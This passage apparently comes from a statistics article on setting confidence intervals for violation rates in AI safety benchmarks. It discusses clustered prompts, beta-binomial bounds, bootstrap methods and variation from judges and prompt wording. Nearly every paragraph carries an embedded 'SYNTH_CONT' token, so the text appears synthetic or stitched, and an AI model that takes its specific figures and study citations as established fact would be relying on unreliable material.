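| 8% | 0.02% | 90% | 96% | 98% |

(The Bayesian interval with a uniform prior has the same coverage as Wilson's at all four rates.)

Drawing the rates uniformly therefore made the normal interval look better than it would on safety data. When the normal interval misses the true rate, it also usually understates it, which is the more dangerous error. At a true rate of 5%, about 12% of normal intervals lie entirely below the true rate and only 0.4% lie entirely above it, because a sample with unusually few violations gives both a low estimate and a small standard error.

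Bowyer and colleagues accept that normal intervals are usually sufficient when their assumptions hold. They argue that the alternatives are just as easy to use and no worse on large samples, and that it is hard to tell in advance whether a sample is large enough. They deliberately avoid naming a minimum number of questions. When violations are rare, the number of prompts is a poor guide to whether the normal interval is reliable. With 1,000 independent prompts and a true rate of 1%, the normal interval still covers the true rate only about 93% of the time, because the expected number of violations is ten.

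Some recent benchmarks already use Wilson's interval for this reason. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026), which tests AI models that control robots, uses it instead of Clopper-Pearson because it is narrower and remains stable near 0% and 100%. That is reasonable, but Wilson's interval doesn't guarantee 95% coverage, since it contains the true rate only 92% of the time when that rate is 1%.

### The beta-binomial model for clustered prompts

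Bowyer and colleagues also simulated questions that come in groups, such as several questions about one passage of text. Only a Bayesian model that included the groups kept its coverage across all sample sizes, while the normal interval with Miller's clustered standard error did not.

Their model is a beta-binomial, which works as follows for a safety cell:

1. The cell has an overall violation rate, θ.
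2. Each seed question t has its own rate, θ_t, drawn from a beta distribution with parameters dθ and d(1 − θ). The average of these rates is θ, and d controls how close they are to it.
3. Each wording of the seed produces a violation with probability θ_t, independently of the other wordings.

A large d makes the seeds nearly identical, while a small d makes most seeds either very safe or very dangerous. The intraclass correlation is ρ = 1/(1 + d), so the running example's ρ of 0.3 corresponds to d = 7/3.

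With θ at 8% and five wordings per seed, the model gives a 78% chance that a seed produces no violations, compared with 66% if the wordings were independent. It also gives a 0.6% chance that all five wordings produce violations, which would happen about three times in a million if they were independent. On average, between four and five out of 20 seeds would produce at least one violation.

To analyse real results, the analyst needs priors for θ and d. Bowyer and colleagues use a uniform prior for θ and a gamma distribution with both parameters equal to 1 for d. Their program draws 10,000 pairs of θ and d from these priors and gives each pair a weight equal to the probability of the observed results under it:

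w = Π_t BetaBin(Y_t; N_t, dθ, d(1 − θ))

Here Y_t is the number of violations among the N_t wordings of seed t, and BetaBin is the probability of that number after averaging over the possible values of θ_t. The program then resamples the 10,000 values of θ in proportion to their weights and takes the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles. This is importance sampling. In a cell with few violations, most of the draws have rates so high that they get almost no weight, so it's worth using more draws. The slowest analysis in the paper took 0.2 seconds, so even a hundred times as many draws would be practical.

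The comparison has two weaknesses. The clustered intervals used a multiplier of 1.96 with no correction for a small number of clusters. Bowyer and colleagues knew of no readily available non-Bayesian method designed for such data, but the t multiplier and Anglin's adjusted Wilson interval exist, and the simulations tested neither.

The other weakness is the prior for d. It makes strong clustering likely, with a median ρ of 0.59 and a 90% chance that ρ is above 0.3. Bowyer and colleagues also drew the simulated values of d from this prior, even when they fixed θ, so the Bayesian model's prior always matched the distribution of clustering in the simulated data. An analyst studying real prompts can't be sure of that match. The simulations show that the model works when its assumptions about clustering are correct, but they don't measure how much coverage it loses when those assumptions are wrong.

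### When there are only a few clusters

Economists have studied the same difficulty for longer, usually with clusters such as states or schools. *Bootstrap-Based Improvements for Inference with Clustered Errors* (Cameron, Gelbach and Douglas Miller, 2008) reports that with five to thirty clusters, standard clustered tests can reject true hypotheses too often, which means the corresponding intervals contain the true value less often than they should. The 20 seeds in the running example fall within this range, as does almost any set of templates.

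*On the Use of Design-Based Simulations* (2026) reports a simulation with four groups in which a clustered test at the 5% level rejected a true hypothesis about 29.6% of the time, compared with about 17.6% for a test that ignored the grouping. Both rates are unacceptably high, but the clustered test was worse because four groups are too few to estimate the variance reliably.

A common remedy is the wild cluster bootstrap, which Cameron and colleagues proposed. To test whether a true rate of 4% is compatible with the results, the computer subtracts 4% from every result. For each seed, it then either keeps all the deviations as they are or reverses all their signs, with equal probability. It does this thousands of times and calculates the t-statistic (the average deviation divided by its clustered standard error) each time. If the real t-statistic is larger in absolute value than 95% of the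 simulated ones, the analyst rejects 4%. The confidence interval contains all the rates that this test does not reject.

The wild bootstrap's correction can be small with about 20 clusters. *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male* (2026), a study of gender in text written by language models, used 22 tasks as clusters. The wild bootstrap raised the p-value of its main result from 0.0002 to 0.0018, which didn't change the conclusion. With five clusters, there are only 32 ways to assign the signs, so the smallest possible p-value is 2/32, or 0.0625, and the test can never reject at the 5% level. *Cluster-Robust Inference in Small Samples Using Bias Corrections* cites work showing that replacing the signs with a six-valued random multiplier improves results with 12 or fewer clusters.

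The same paper compares the wild bootstrap with a jackknife method and with its own correction for bias in the variance estimate. No method was best in every simulation. The correction can give a negative variance estimate when very few clusters receive the treatment. It adds little in a cell with equal numbers of wordings per seed, because multiplying by G/(G − 1) already removes the bias there. But an unbiased variance estimate doesn't guarantee correct coverage, since the t-statistic may still not follow a t distribution.

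Low violation rates make this last problem worse. The wild bootstrap produces symmetric variation by reversing signs, but the seed rates in a safe cell are very lopsided, with most at zero and a few far above it. So although results from economics show that 20 clusters are few enough to cause trouble, they don't show that the usual remedies work when violations are rare.

### No violations in a clustered cell

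Normal and bootstrap intervals have zero width when a cell has no violations or only violations, because the results don't vary. *LatentMD* (2026), a benchmark of formatting errors, gives the example of 180 failures in 180 attempts, for which the normal interval is 100% to 100%. The wild bootstrap doesn't help, because computing its t-statistic would mean dividing by a standard error of zero.

Zero counts are also more common when prompts share seeds. With 20 seeds of five wordings, ρ = 0.3 and a true rate of 2%, the beta-binomial model gives a 29% chance of no violations, compared with 13% for independent prompts. Any method that produces a zero-width interval when there are no violations can therefore have at most 71% coverage. At a true rate of 1%, the limit is 46%.

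The problem remains when a cell has one violation. The observed rate is 1%, and the clustered standard error, corrected for 20 clusters, is 1 percentage point. With the t multiplier of 2.09, the interval extends up to 3.1%. This is barely above the 3.0% bound for a cell with no violations in 100 independent prompts, and well below the corresponding bound for clustered prompts.

To find that bound, suppose that one wording of a seed has produced a harmless answer. The seed is then more likely to be a safe one, so a harmless answer to the next wording is less informative. If the first k wordings were all harmless, the beta-binomial model gives the next one a probability of

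(d(1 − θ) + k) / (d + k) = 1 − θ × d/(d + k)

of being harmless too. With d = 7/3, the five wordings are worth 1, 0.70, 0.54, 0.44 and 0.37 independent prompts, or about 3.04 in total. Twenty seeds are therefore worth about 61 independent prompts, and the rule of three gives an upper bound of 4.9%. The exact calculation multiplies the five probabilities, raises the product to the power of 20 and finds the θ for which the result is 0.05. This gives 4.8%.

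The shortcut of dividing 3 by the effective sample size gives 6.6%, because it treats each seed as only 5/2.2, or 2.27, independent prompts. The design effect measures how much clustering increases the variance, which depends on both the number of dangerous seeds and the number of violations each produces. But the probability of a zero count depends only on whether each seed produces any violations. A seed that would fail on all five wordings adds much more to the variance than one that would fail once, but either would prevent a zero count.

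The 4.8% bound depends on the assumption that seed rates follow a beta distribution. Other distributions with the same ρ of 0.3 give bounds between 3.9% and 5.4%. The bound is highest when some seeds have a violation rate of zero and all the others share the same nonzero rate. The shortcut is too high in every case, so it is conservative.

Uncertainty about ρ matters more:

| Assumed ρ | Beta-binomial bound | 3 divided by effective sample size |
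|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 0.1 | 3.5% | 4.2% |
| 0.3 | 4.8% | 6.6% |
| 0.5 | 6.4% | 9.0% |
| 1 | 13.9% | 15.0% |

A cell with no violations can't show which row is right. Using Bowyer and colleagues' prior for d instead of assuming a value of ρ gives a one-sided 95% bound of about 9%, because that prior favors strong clustering. The 13.9% bound in the last row is valid however correlated the results are across wordings, as long as the seeds are independent. It bounds the share of seeds that would produce any violation, and the violation rate can't be higher than that share.

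Other intervals avoid zero width by allowing for the largest difference that could have occurred. *Scoring What Matters* (2026) simulated several methods for comparing language models, with 2,000 repetitions and samples of 8 to 64. Two of them, the range interval and the empirical Bernstein interval, keep a positive width even when every observed difference is zero. However, they are wide in a small cell. When there are no violations in 100 independent prompts, a common version of the empirical Bernstein bound gives an upper limit of 8.7% on the violation rate. The limit rises to 45% when the bound is applied to the averages of 20 seeds.

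None of these methods can give a useful lower limit for a cell with no harmful answers. The Clopper-Pearson lower bound is zero in that case, as *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) points out. The Bayesian interval's lower end is slightly above zero, but only because the interval always leaves out the lowest 2.5% of the distribution. A one-sided bound is more sensible for these cells.

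Zero counts therefore can't show which of two safe models is safer. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) compared a model before and after fine-tuning (additional training). Two thousand answers from each version typically included no failures, and telling the two rates apart by sampling alone took a few hundred thousand answers in total. The paper instead reverses the effect of fine-tuning on the model's word probabilities, which makes failures more common. It measures the failure rate there and extrapolates back to the normal setting along a straight line on a logarithmic scale. This could greatly reduce the number of prompts a developer needs, but it requires access to the model's internal probabilities and assumes the line stays straight where nobody has observed any failures.

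### Choosing an interval

The right interval depends on the number of prompts, the number of seeds, and how many of those seeds produce violations. The cut-offs below are judgements, because none of these simulations combines clustered prompts with rates of 1% or 2%.

| Cell | Suggested interval |
|---|---|
| Independent prompts, no violations | One-sided bound of 3/n |
| Independent prompts, one or more violations | Wilson, or Clopper-Pearson if coverage must never fall below 95% |
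| Clustered prompts, no violations | Beta-binomial bound, for both a likely and a high value of ρ |
| 10 or more clusters, violations in fewer than about 10 | Bayesian beta-binomial, or Wilson with Anglin's adjusted sample size |
| More than about 30 clusters, violations in at least 10 | Clustered standard error with the t multiplier |
| Fewer than 10 clusters, violations common | Wild cluster bootstrap with six-valued multipliers |
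| Fewer than 10 clusters, violations rare | An interval for these particular clusters only |

The choice of interval depends on the number of prompts only when the prompts are independent. Even then, Wilson's interval works as well for 30 prompts as for 3,000. The normal interval is also adequate with thousands of independent prompts and at least several dozen violations.

The running example, with 8 violations in 100 prompts from 20 seeds, belongs in the fourth row because eight violations can come from at most eight seeds. Wilson's interval with Anglin's adjustment is the easier option there. The Bayesian model is better when ρ is uncertain, if the analyst replaces the prior for d with one based on similar prompts. With so few violations, the analyst should try at least two such priors and publish both intervals if they lead to different conclusions.

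## How strongly prompts from one source agree in real data

The calculations for the running example assume a ρ of 0.3, and the number of prompts required depends heavily on that value. At a violation rate of 8%, a half-width of 5 points requires about 160 prompts if ρ is 0.1 and about 340 if it is 0.5. Several evaluations now publish either ρ or enough detail to calculate it, though most test something other than safety.

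### Early ratios from capability tests

Miller compared clustered and ordinary standard errors on three capability tests, using results from Anthropic's models. In DROP and RACE-H, which test reading comprehension, a cluster is the set of questions about one passage. In MGSM, it is one grade-school maths problem in ten languages. The clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one for DROP (9,622 questions on 588 passages), 1.88 times for MGSM (2,500 questions from 250 problems) and 1.10 times for RACE-H (3,498 questions on 1,045 passages).

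The square of each ratio is the design effect. If the clusters are equal in size, subtracting 1 and dividing by m − 1 then gives a ρ of about 0.54 for DROP, 0.28 for MGSM and 0.09 for RACE-H. (Unequal clusters would make the true values lower.)

These values would have been hard to guess from how the questions were written. DROP and RACE-H both ask different questions about a shared passage, yet ρ is six times as high in DROP. MGSM's translations of a single maths problem have almost the same content, but their results agree less than those for DROP's different questions. Of the three, MGSM is the most similar to a set of seed prompts with rewordings, and its ρ is close to 0.3.

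### Questions built from rules

*DiagnosticIQ* (De Silva, Patel and colleagues, 2026) turned 118 expert rules for maintaining industrial equipment into multiple-choice questions. Its clustering analysis covers 5,180 questions, about 44 per rule, and measures whether a model chooses the right answer. The paper reports an average ρ of 0.896 within rules and a design effect of about 40, which would make the 5,180 questions equivalent to about 130 independent ones.

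The published ρ of 0.896 is probably too high. If it were right, a model would answer nearly all or nearly none of the questions correctly for almost every rule. But only 7.3% of the combinations of rule and model had exactly 0% or 100% accuracy, and on average only 18.8% of rules were within 10 points of either extreme. De Silva and colleagues also calculated intervals directly from the rule averages, without using ρ, and these were 3.2 times as wide as the ordinary ones. This implies a design effect of about 10 and a ρ of about 0.2, so the questions would give about as much information as 500 independent ones. The published figure may instead be the reliability of a rule's average over all its questions, which can be high even when single questions agree only weakly.

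The test comparing the top two models doesn't depend on which ρ is right, because it treats each rule's average as one observation. The difference between them isn't significant whether the test uses the 116 rule averages (p = 0.51) or treats all the questions as independent, as De Silva and colleagues did (p = 0.15).

### Repeated answers to one prompt

*Who Gets Named* (Żatuchin, 2026) measured how often AI models with web search name a specific person when a user asks for, say, the best estate agent in Warsaw. Four models answered each of 120 prompts five times, so each prompt forms a cluster of 20 answers. The models named someone in 25.8% of the answers. The ρ was 0.258, which gives a design effect of 5.9, so the 2,400 answers held about as much information as 407 independent ones.

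Correcting for clustering changed one of the study's conclusions. The models named someone 36.7% of the time on nine English prompts and 15.6% of the time on exact translations of them. The p-value for the difference was 0.000007 when all 360 answers were treated as independent and 0.074 after the correction.

A single model would probably have had a higher ρ, because the four models named people at rates from 9.3% to 38.0%, and these differences count as variation within prompts.

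Zhang and Martinez (2026), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, measured ρ separately for each of seven open-weight models. The models judged whether answers to reasoning questions agreed with a reference answer, rating each item ten times under each of three sets of instructions. On the main set of 150 items, ρ was between 0.50 and 0.93 and the design effect was between about 5.5 and 9.3, so ten ratings gave as much information as one to two independent ratings. Larger models weren't noticeably more or less consistent than smaller ones.

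Zhang and Martinez used the ratings to estimate how often each model accepts a wrong answer, and compared the estimates with human labels. When they used a method that ignores this correlation and treats repeated ratings as independent, the 95% intervals did not contain the value from the human labels in any of the 42 combinations of model, instructions and item set.

For a given model and set of prompts, ρ for repeated answers is also an upper limit on ρ for rewordings. Two rewordings share only the seed, while two answers to the same prompt share the wording as well.

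### Seed families in a multilingual safety benchmark

Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, built a large set of prompts for testing and training models' refusals in many languages. For testing, they took 200 harmful requests from HarmBench, an English safety benchmark. They replaced the harmful words in each request with blanks, translated the text, paraphrased it twice and filled the blanks in five ways. One request could therefore produce 15 harmful prompts in each of 60 languages, or up to 900.

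All the prompts in such a family inherit the content of the original request, so Neuwinger and colleagues don't treat them as independent. They use a cluster bootstrap with 2,000 draws that keeps each family together. The violation rates and 95% intervals for four of the models are:

| Model | Original English requests | Average over translated prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 13.0% (8.5% to 18.0%) | 5.3% (4.5% to 6.1%) |
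| Gemma-4-31B | 6.5% (3.5% to 10.0%) | 4.2% (3.3% to 5.2%) |
| Apertus-70B | 8.5% (5.0% to 12.5%) | 13.0% (11.1% to 15.1%) |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 0.0% (0.0% to 0.0%) | 13.7% (12.2% to 15.2%) |

Neuwinger and colleagues describe the multilingual intervals as about 1.5 to 4 points wide, while the widest English interval in the table is 9.5 points. Both columns come from the same 200 requests. The English column has one prompt per request, so the wording of each prompt affects the result. The multilingual averages use hundreds of prompts per request, which removes almost all the variation within each request's family of prompts and leaves the variation between families.

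(With no violations, Olmo's English interval has no width. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.5%.)

Neuwinger and colleagues don't publish ρ, but it can be estimated from their intervals. When clusters are this large, the variance of the average is approximately ρ × p(1 − p) / 200. For the five models with translated violation rates above 4%, this gives a ρ of 0.07 to 0.18. Even these modest correlations produce design effects of roughly 60 to 160, because the families are so large. The 180,000 prompts that the method could produce would give only as much precision as about 1,100 to 3,000 independent ones.

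One comparison in the paper resamples languages instead of families to test whether models violate more often when prompts mention local groups, events or institutions. For Apertus-8B, the violation rate was 2.3 points higher with local references (interval 1.3 to 3.2 points). But every language uses the same requests. The family-based intervals for the two rates imply a standard error of at least 1.2 points for the difference, even if the rates were perfectly correlated across requests. An interval based on families would therefore extend at least 2.3 points either side of the estimate, just enough to reach zero. The increase may hold for other languages, but these results don't show that it would hold for other requests.

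### Comparing the values

Design effects from clusters of different sizes aren't directly comparable, so the last column of the next table shows the design effect each ρ would produce with clusters of five, as in the running example.

| Data | Cluster | Results per cluster | ρ | Design effect | Design effect for clusters of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | Passage | 16 | 0.54 | 9.3 | 3.2 |
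| MGSM | Maths problem | 10 | 0.28 | 3.5 | 2.1 |
| RACE-H | Passage | 3 | 0.09 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| DiagnosticIQ, as published | Rule | 44 | 0.90 | 40 | 4.6 |
| DiagnosticIQ, from its intervals | Rule | 44 | 0.2 | 10 | 1.9 |
| Naming people | Prompt | 20 | 0.26 | 5.9 | 2.0 |
| Repeated ratings | Item | 10 | 0.50 to 0.93 | 5.5 to 9.3 | 3.0 to 4.7 |
| HarmBench families | Request | Up to 900 | 0.07 to 0.18 | 60 to 160 | 1.3 to 1.7 |

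### Why a value may not transfer

Even with the same models and judge, ρ can change with the prompts. Neuwinger and colleagues also tested their models on prompts derived from 500 requests in another collection, WildGuardMix. If they tested most of these requests in most of the 44 languages, the intervals imply a ρ of 0.18 to 0.33 for the same five models, higher for each model than on HarmBench. This may be partly because the WildGuardMix requests use more elaborate framing to get around a model's safety training, while the HarmBench requests are short and direct.

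A ρ calculated for a whole benchmark may also be wrong for a single category. In Żatuchin's study, the models named people at almost the same rate in Poland (31.3%) as in the Baltic countries (32.3%), but the design effect was 2.31 in Poland, which implies a ρ of 0.07, and 8.86 in the Baltics, which implies a ρ of 0.41. The Baltic rate was 55.8% for estate agents and 1.5% for insurance brokers, and differences between the three professions account for more than half of the Baltic ρ. Similarly, a ρ calculated across a whole safety benchmark would include differences between hazard categories, so it could be much too high for planning one cell.

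ρ also depends on the violation rate. Suppose that each prompt puts pressure on a model, and that the model violates when the pressure exceeds a threshold. Suppose also that pressure is normally distributed, with half of its variance coming from the seed and half from the wording. For a model that violates on half of the prompts, ρ is 0.33. For safer models with higher thresholds, ρ on the same prompts is 0.23 at a violation rate of 8% and 0.12 at 1%.

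A value measured on a less safe model, or on a capability test with many wrong answers, may therefore be too high for a safe model. It could also be too low if safety training has eliminated scattered failures but left a few seeds that produce violations in every wording.

### Estimating ρ from a pilot

A pilot with the designer's own prompts avoids most of these problems. Zhang and Martinez's way of calculating ρ works for any set of equal clusters. For a pilot of 20 seeds with five wordings each, the steps are:

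1. Calculate each seed's violation rate and the variance of the 20 rates.
2. Calculate the variance that independent wordings would produce, p̂(1 − p̂)/5.
3. Divide the first variance by the second to get the design effect.
4. Subtract 1 and divide by 4 to get ρ.

Suppose that the pilot has eight violations: three on one seed, two on another and one on each of three more. The seed rates have a variance of 0.0269, and independent wordings would give 0.0736/5, or 0.0147. The design effect is 1.83 and ρ is 0.21. (The analysis-of-variance formula gives 0.20.)

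The same eight violations could easily have fallen differently:

| Violations on each affected seed | Estimated ρ | Prompts needed for ±5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | −0.08 | 114, treating ρ as 0 |
| 2, 2, 2, 1, 1 | 0.14 | 175 |
| 3, 2, 1, 1, 1 | 0.21 | 207 |
| 4, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.35 | 272 |
| 5, 1, 1, 1 | 0.64 | 401 |

Moving one violation from one seed to another raises ρ from 0.21 to 0.35 and the required number of prompts by 65. Under the beta-binomial model, with a true rate of 8% and a true ρ of 0.3, the standard error of the estimated ρ is about 0.2, although this large-sample approximation is rough for 20 seeds. An estimate of 0.3 from such a pilot is therefore compatible with anything from no clustering, which would require 114 prompts, to a ρ of about 0.7, which would require about 430.

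Dividing the pilot's 100 prompts differently between seeds and wordings doesn't help much. Fifty seeds with two wordings each would estimate ρ about as precisely as 20 seeds with five each. Halving the standard error of ρ takes about four times as many seeds.

Combining cells is more practical. The designer divides the sum of the cells' observed variances by the sum of the variances expected from independent wordings. The designer has to measure each cell's variance around that cell's own average, or differences between cells will look like clustering. With 36 cells of 20 separate seeds, the standard error falls to about 0.03 if all the cells have similar violation rates and the same ρ. If ρ varies, the result is an average that will be too low for some cells.

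A designer who can't run a pilot could assume a ρ of 0.3 when planning rewordings, then check whether the design would still be acceptable at 0.5. A ρ of 0.3 is near the top of the range that Neuwinger and colleagues' intervals imply, and 0.5 allows for a model that fails on a few seeds almost regardless of wording.

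## Experiments that vary prompts, judges and settings

Clustered standard errors measure the uncertainty that comes from the choice of prompts. The judge, its instructions and the model's settings usually stay the same throughout an evaluation, but changing any of them can also change the violation rate. Several experiments from 2026 varied one or more of them. Their results help show when more prompts are worth collecting, because extra prompts average out influences that differ from prompt to prompt but not those that all prompts share.

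### How much of the error comes from the judge

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) reports a G study on AILuminate. Four models answered 36 of the benchmark's demonstration prompts. Messing excluded three answers, which left 141 items, each a prompt and one model's answer. Three AI judges rated the items repeatedly under five wordings of their instructions. About 94% of the verdicts were "safe", and most of the variance came from borderline answers.

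| Source of variance in the average rating | Share | Do more prompts reduce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Some judges are stricter than others | 43.8% | No |
| Items in a hazard category differ | 20.8% | Yes |
| Judges disagree about particular items | 16.7% | Yes |
| A wording affects judges differently | 12.4% | No |
| Everything else | 6.3% | Partly |

The two sources of variance that more prompts can't reduce make up 56.2% of the total, so even unlimited prompts would lower the standard error by at most 25%. The shares appear to describe the full design, which already averages over three judges and five wordings. With one judge instead of three, the largest possible reduction in the standard error would be about 17%.

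Messing then used a D study to compare 360 possible designs. The starting point was 141 items with one judge, one wording and one rating each. Using three judges and three wordings would cut the projected standard error by 49% but require nine times as many ratings. The full design, with five wordings and eight repetitions, would require 120 times as many ratings as the starting point and reduce the error by another 5%. Keeping the original number of ratings but using fewer items and more judges would reduce the starting point's error by 9%.

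These results are for the average over all hazard categories. Differences between items matter more within a single category, which has fewer items. If a category had the same variances as the whole set, the item-related and judge-related parts would be equal at about 94 items, so the choice of prompts and the choice of judge would matter about equally in a cell of 100 prompts.

The exact shares are uncertain, though, because 36 prompts average only three per category. Messing also counts four models' answers to one prompt as four separate items, although they may well agree. If their correlation were 0.3, the true variance from items would be nearly twice the estimate. The analysis also averages over the four models, whereas a benchmark publishes a rate for each model.

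The judge variance is even harder to estimate because it comes from only three judges. If they represent a wider population, a 95% interval for that variance runs from about a quarter of the estimate to 40 times the estimate. Leaving out any one judge kept the total judge-related share between 68% and 83%, so no single judge explains the result. This check can't show how a fourth judge would change it.

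MLCommons paid Messing's salary for the study, and the results favour panels of judges like the one in its own AILuminate 1.0, so an independent replication would be valuable. (Since version 1.2, AILuminate has used a single evaluator that MLCommons trained.)

### Why intervals can get worse with more prompts

An interval that does not account for the choice of judge is centred on one judge's violation rate. Adding prompts narrows the interval but does not move it towards the rate other judges would give.

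In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) had two AI judges, Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Haiku, label the same 35,005 answers from two small open models to harmful requests. The judges agreed on 89.1% of the answers, but Llama marked 5.6% as full compliance and Claude marked 8.3%. Using more prompts would not remove this 2.7-point difference.

Suppose that judges' rates for a model have a standard deviation of τ around the average over all suitable judges. With M judges, the standard error for that average is

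SE(total) = √( SE² + τ²/M )

where SE is the clustered standard error from the choice of prompts. If τ is 2 points, two judges will typically differ by about 2.8 points, close to the difference in Larsen's data. The next table applies this to the running example, with a true rate of 8%, five wordings per seed, ρ = 0.3 and one judge.

| Prompts | Interval ignoring the judge | Coverage | Interval including the judge |
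|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±7.9 points | 92% | ±8.8 points |
| 1,000 | ±2.5 points | 71% | ±4.6 points |
| 10,000 | ±0.8 points | 30% | ±4.0 points |

With 100 prompts, ignoring variation between judges matters little because the interval is already wide. With 10,000, an interval that ignores it is so narrow that it usually misses the true rate. The correct interval can't be narrower than ±3.9 points with one judge or ±2.3 with three, however many prompts are used.

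Messing found the same pattern in 4,676 pairs of chatbot answers from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers. Three AI judges chose between the answers under five wordings of their instructions. Intervals based on one judge and one wording had reasonable coverage with 100 pairs but only 78% with 2,000. Intervals that included variation between judges and wordings kept coverage at 95% or above.

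Whether to include this variation depends on what the rate is meant to describe. If a benchmark defines a violation as whatever its official judge marks as one, the ordinary clustered standard error is correct. In Messing's simulations, the wider intervals covered the rate for a fixed panel of judges 99% to 100% of the time, which is more than necessary. But a company needs the wider interval if it wants to know how often a chatbot gives harmful answers, rather than how often one evaluator flags them.

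A fixed judge also helps in comparing two models, because its general strictness affects both rates and partly cancels. Any extra leniency towards one model's style does not cancel. Messing's analysis does not separate such effects, so it can't show how much they matter.

### Changing the judge's instructions

Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, varied only the judge's instructions. Six models each answered 400 HarmBench requests once. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then judged the same answers under 12 sets of instructions, all with the same definition of harm. The instructions asked for either a separate assessment of each claim or one overall assessment, and either did or didn't describe the judge as a safety expert. Zhang wrote three wordings for each of the four combinations.

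DeepSeek V3's violation rate ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% depending on the instructions, while GPT-4.1's changed by only 2.1 points. The average range across the six models was 13.4 points. Most of this variation came from wording, since the three versions of a single combination differed by an average of 10.8 points.

Differences between sets of instructions can be much larger than the sampling error for a model with a rate near 10%. Kimi K2.5 averaged 10.5% over the 12 sets, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points, while the standard error for 400 independent prompts at that rate is 1.5 points. For GPT-4.1, the standard deviation was 0.7 points and the standard error was 1.0 points, so the choice of prompts mattered slightly more than the choice of instructions.

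The effect also varied greatly by hazard category:

| Category | Prompts | Average violation rate | Range over 12 sets of instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright | 100 | 17.5% | 39.6 points |
| Misinformation | 65 | 7.3% | 5.4 points |
| Chemical and biological | 56 | 5.5% | 4.3 points |
| Cybercrime | 67 | 15.0% | 3.5 points |
| Illegal activities | 65 | 3.4% | 3.1 points |
| General harm | 22 | 0.8% | 1.6 points |
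| Harassment | 25 | 0.0% | 0.0 points |

Averaged over the six models, the overall rate had a range of 11.9 points, and copyright accounts for most of it. Copyright contains a quarter of the prompts, so its range of 39.6 points can move the overall rate by 9.9 points. The other six categories together can move it by at most 2.7. The zero for harassment doesn't show that its score is especially reliable, because the judge found no violations in that category.

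A clearer standard for what counts as a violation would improve the copyright estimates more than additional prompts would. In most of the other categories, the choice of prompts is probably a larger source of error than the choice of instructions. Prompts alone give a single model's rate in those categories a standard error of roughly 2 to 4 points, while the ranges in the table suggest standard deviations of 1 to 2 points between sets of instructions. But the table appears to pool the six models, so the instructions could matter more for some of them.

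In both Zhang's and Messing's studies, a single judge's rate depends heavily on how its instructions are worded. Wording on its own contributed less than 0.5% of the variance in Messing's study, but that share leaves out wording's effect on particular judges. An experiment with one judge, like Zhang's, can't separate the two effects. Messing's 12.4% for the judge-specific effect is an average over three judges and five wordings. Without that averaging, the effect would have a variance about 1.4 times that of the differences between judges. (Rescaling the four largest shares in this way also reproduces Messing's projected reduction of 49%.)

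Zhang also tested three judge models but gave each one different instructions. GLM-5 had the highest average violation rate, at 14.2%, compared with 8.6% for MiniMax M2 and 7.9% for Claude. This doesn't make GLM-5 the strictest judge, because its instructions had also produced the highest rates from Claude, about 17% on average. Claude averaged about 11.6% on MiniMax's instructions, so its rates were about 3 points higher than each of the other judges' when the instructions were the same.

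Nobody labelled the answers by hand in this study, so it can't show which instructions are most accurate. Averaging over several wordings would make the rate less dependent on any one of them, but would not correct a mistake they share.

### Rewording the requests

Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, varied the requests instead. They sent five models 370 harmful requests from HarmBench and AdvBench, a similar collection, each in five forms: the original English, a machine paraphrase, a Chinese translation, a mixture of English and Chinese, and an indirect question. One judge scored all the answers, and its scores closely matched a person's labels for 185 of them, including in Chinese.

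| Model | Violation rate, original form | Average over five forms | Requests with a violation in any form |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.6% | 8.8% | 16.8% |
| GPT-4o | 5.4% | 5.8% | 12.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.1% | 13.9% | 20.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.9% | 10.2% | 27.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.9% | 15.7% | 25.1% |

No form was the most dangerous for every model. Only 6 of the 20 comparisons with the original form were statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, and most of those showed fewer violations than the original. Still, depending on the model, 5% to 13% of the 370 requests produced no violation in their original form but did in another.

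Zhou and colleagues conclude that the original prompts underestimate unsafe behaviour. That holds for the share of requests that fail in at least one form, but not for the ordinary violation rate, which was higher for the original form than for the average in three of the five models. The share failing in any form can't be lower than the rate for the worst single form, and it can only grow as evaluators add more forms. The reported gap of 3.3 to 12.9 points between the two is therefore specific to these five forms and isn't a general correction for benchmarks.

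Under the beta-binomial model, the table's last two columns also give rough estimates of ρ for the kind of clusters in the running example, about 0.3 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.5 to 0.75 for the others. At a ρ of 0.5, 100 prompts from 20 seeds give only as much information as about 33 independent prompts. Three of the four rewordings used the same Chinese translation software, which may have made their results more alike. Even so, the estimates are well above those from the large multilingual families, which is a reason to check any design at a ρ of 0.5.

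Extra wordings add little precision, but they are needed to find requests that fail only when worded in certain ways. On average, testing one wording found 53% of the requests that failed in any of the five, and testing three found 85%. The wordings must also ask for the same thing. The judge rated the indirect questions as preserving the original intent only 82% of the time, so some of the safe answers to them may be answers to milder requests.

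### Asking the same question again

The temperature setting controls how much randomness there is in a model's answers, and a random seed is a number that starts the random-number generator. (It has nothing to do with a seed question.)

Larsen sent 876 harmful requests to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every request 20 times, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures. A judge labelled each answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of requests received more than one label across their 20 answers. When only the random seed changed, an average of 7.8% of requests received more than one label at a temperature of 0, and 19.4% did at a temperature of 1.

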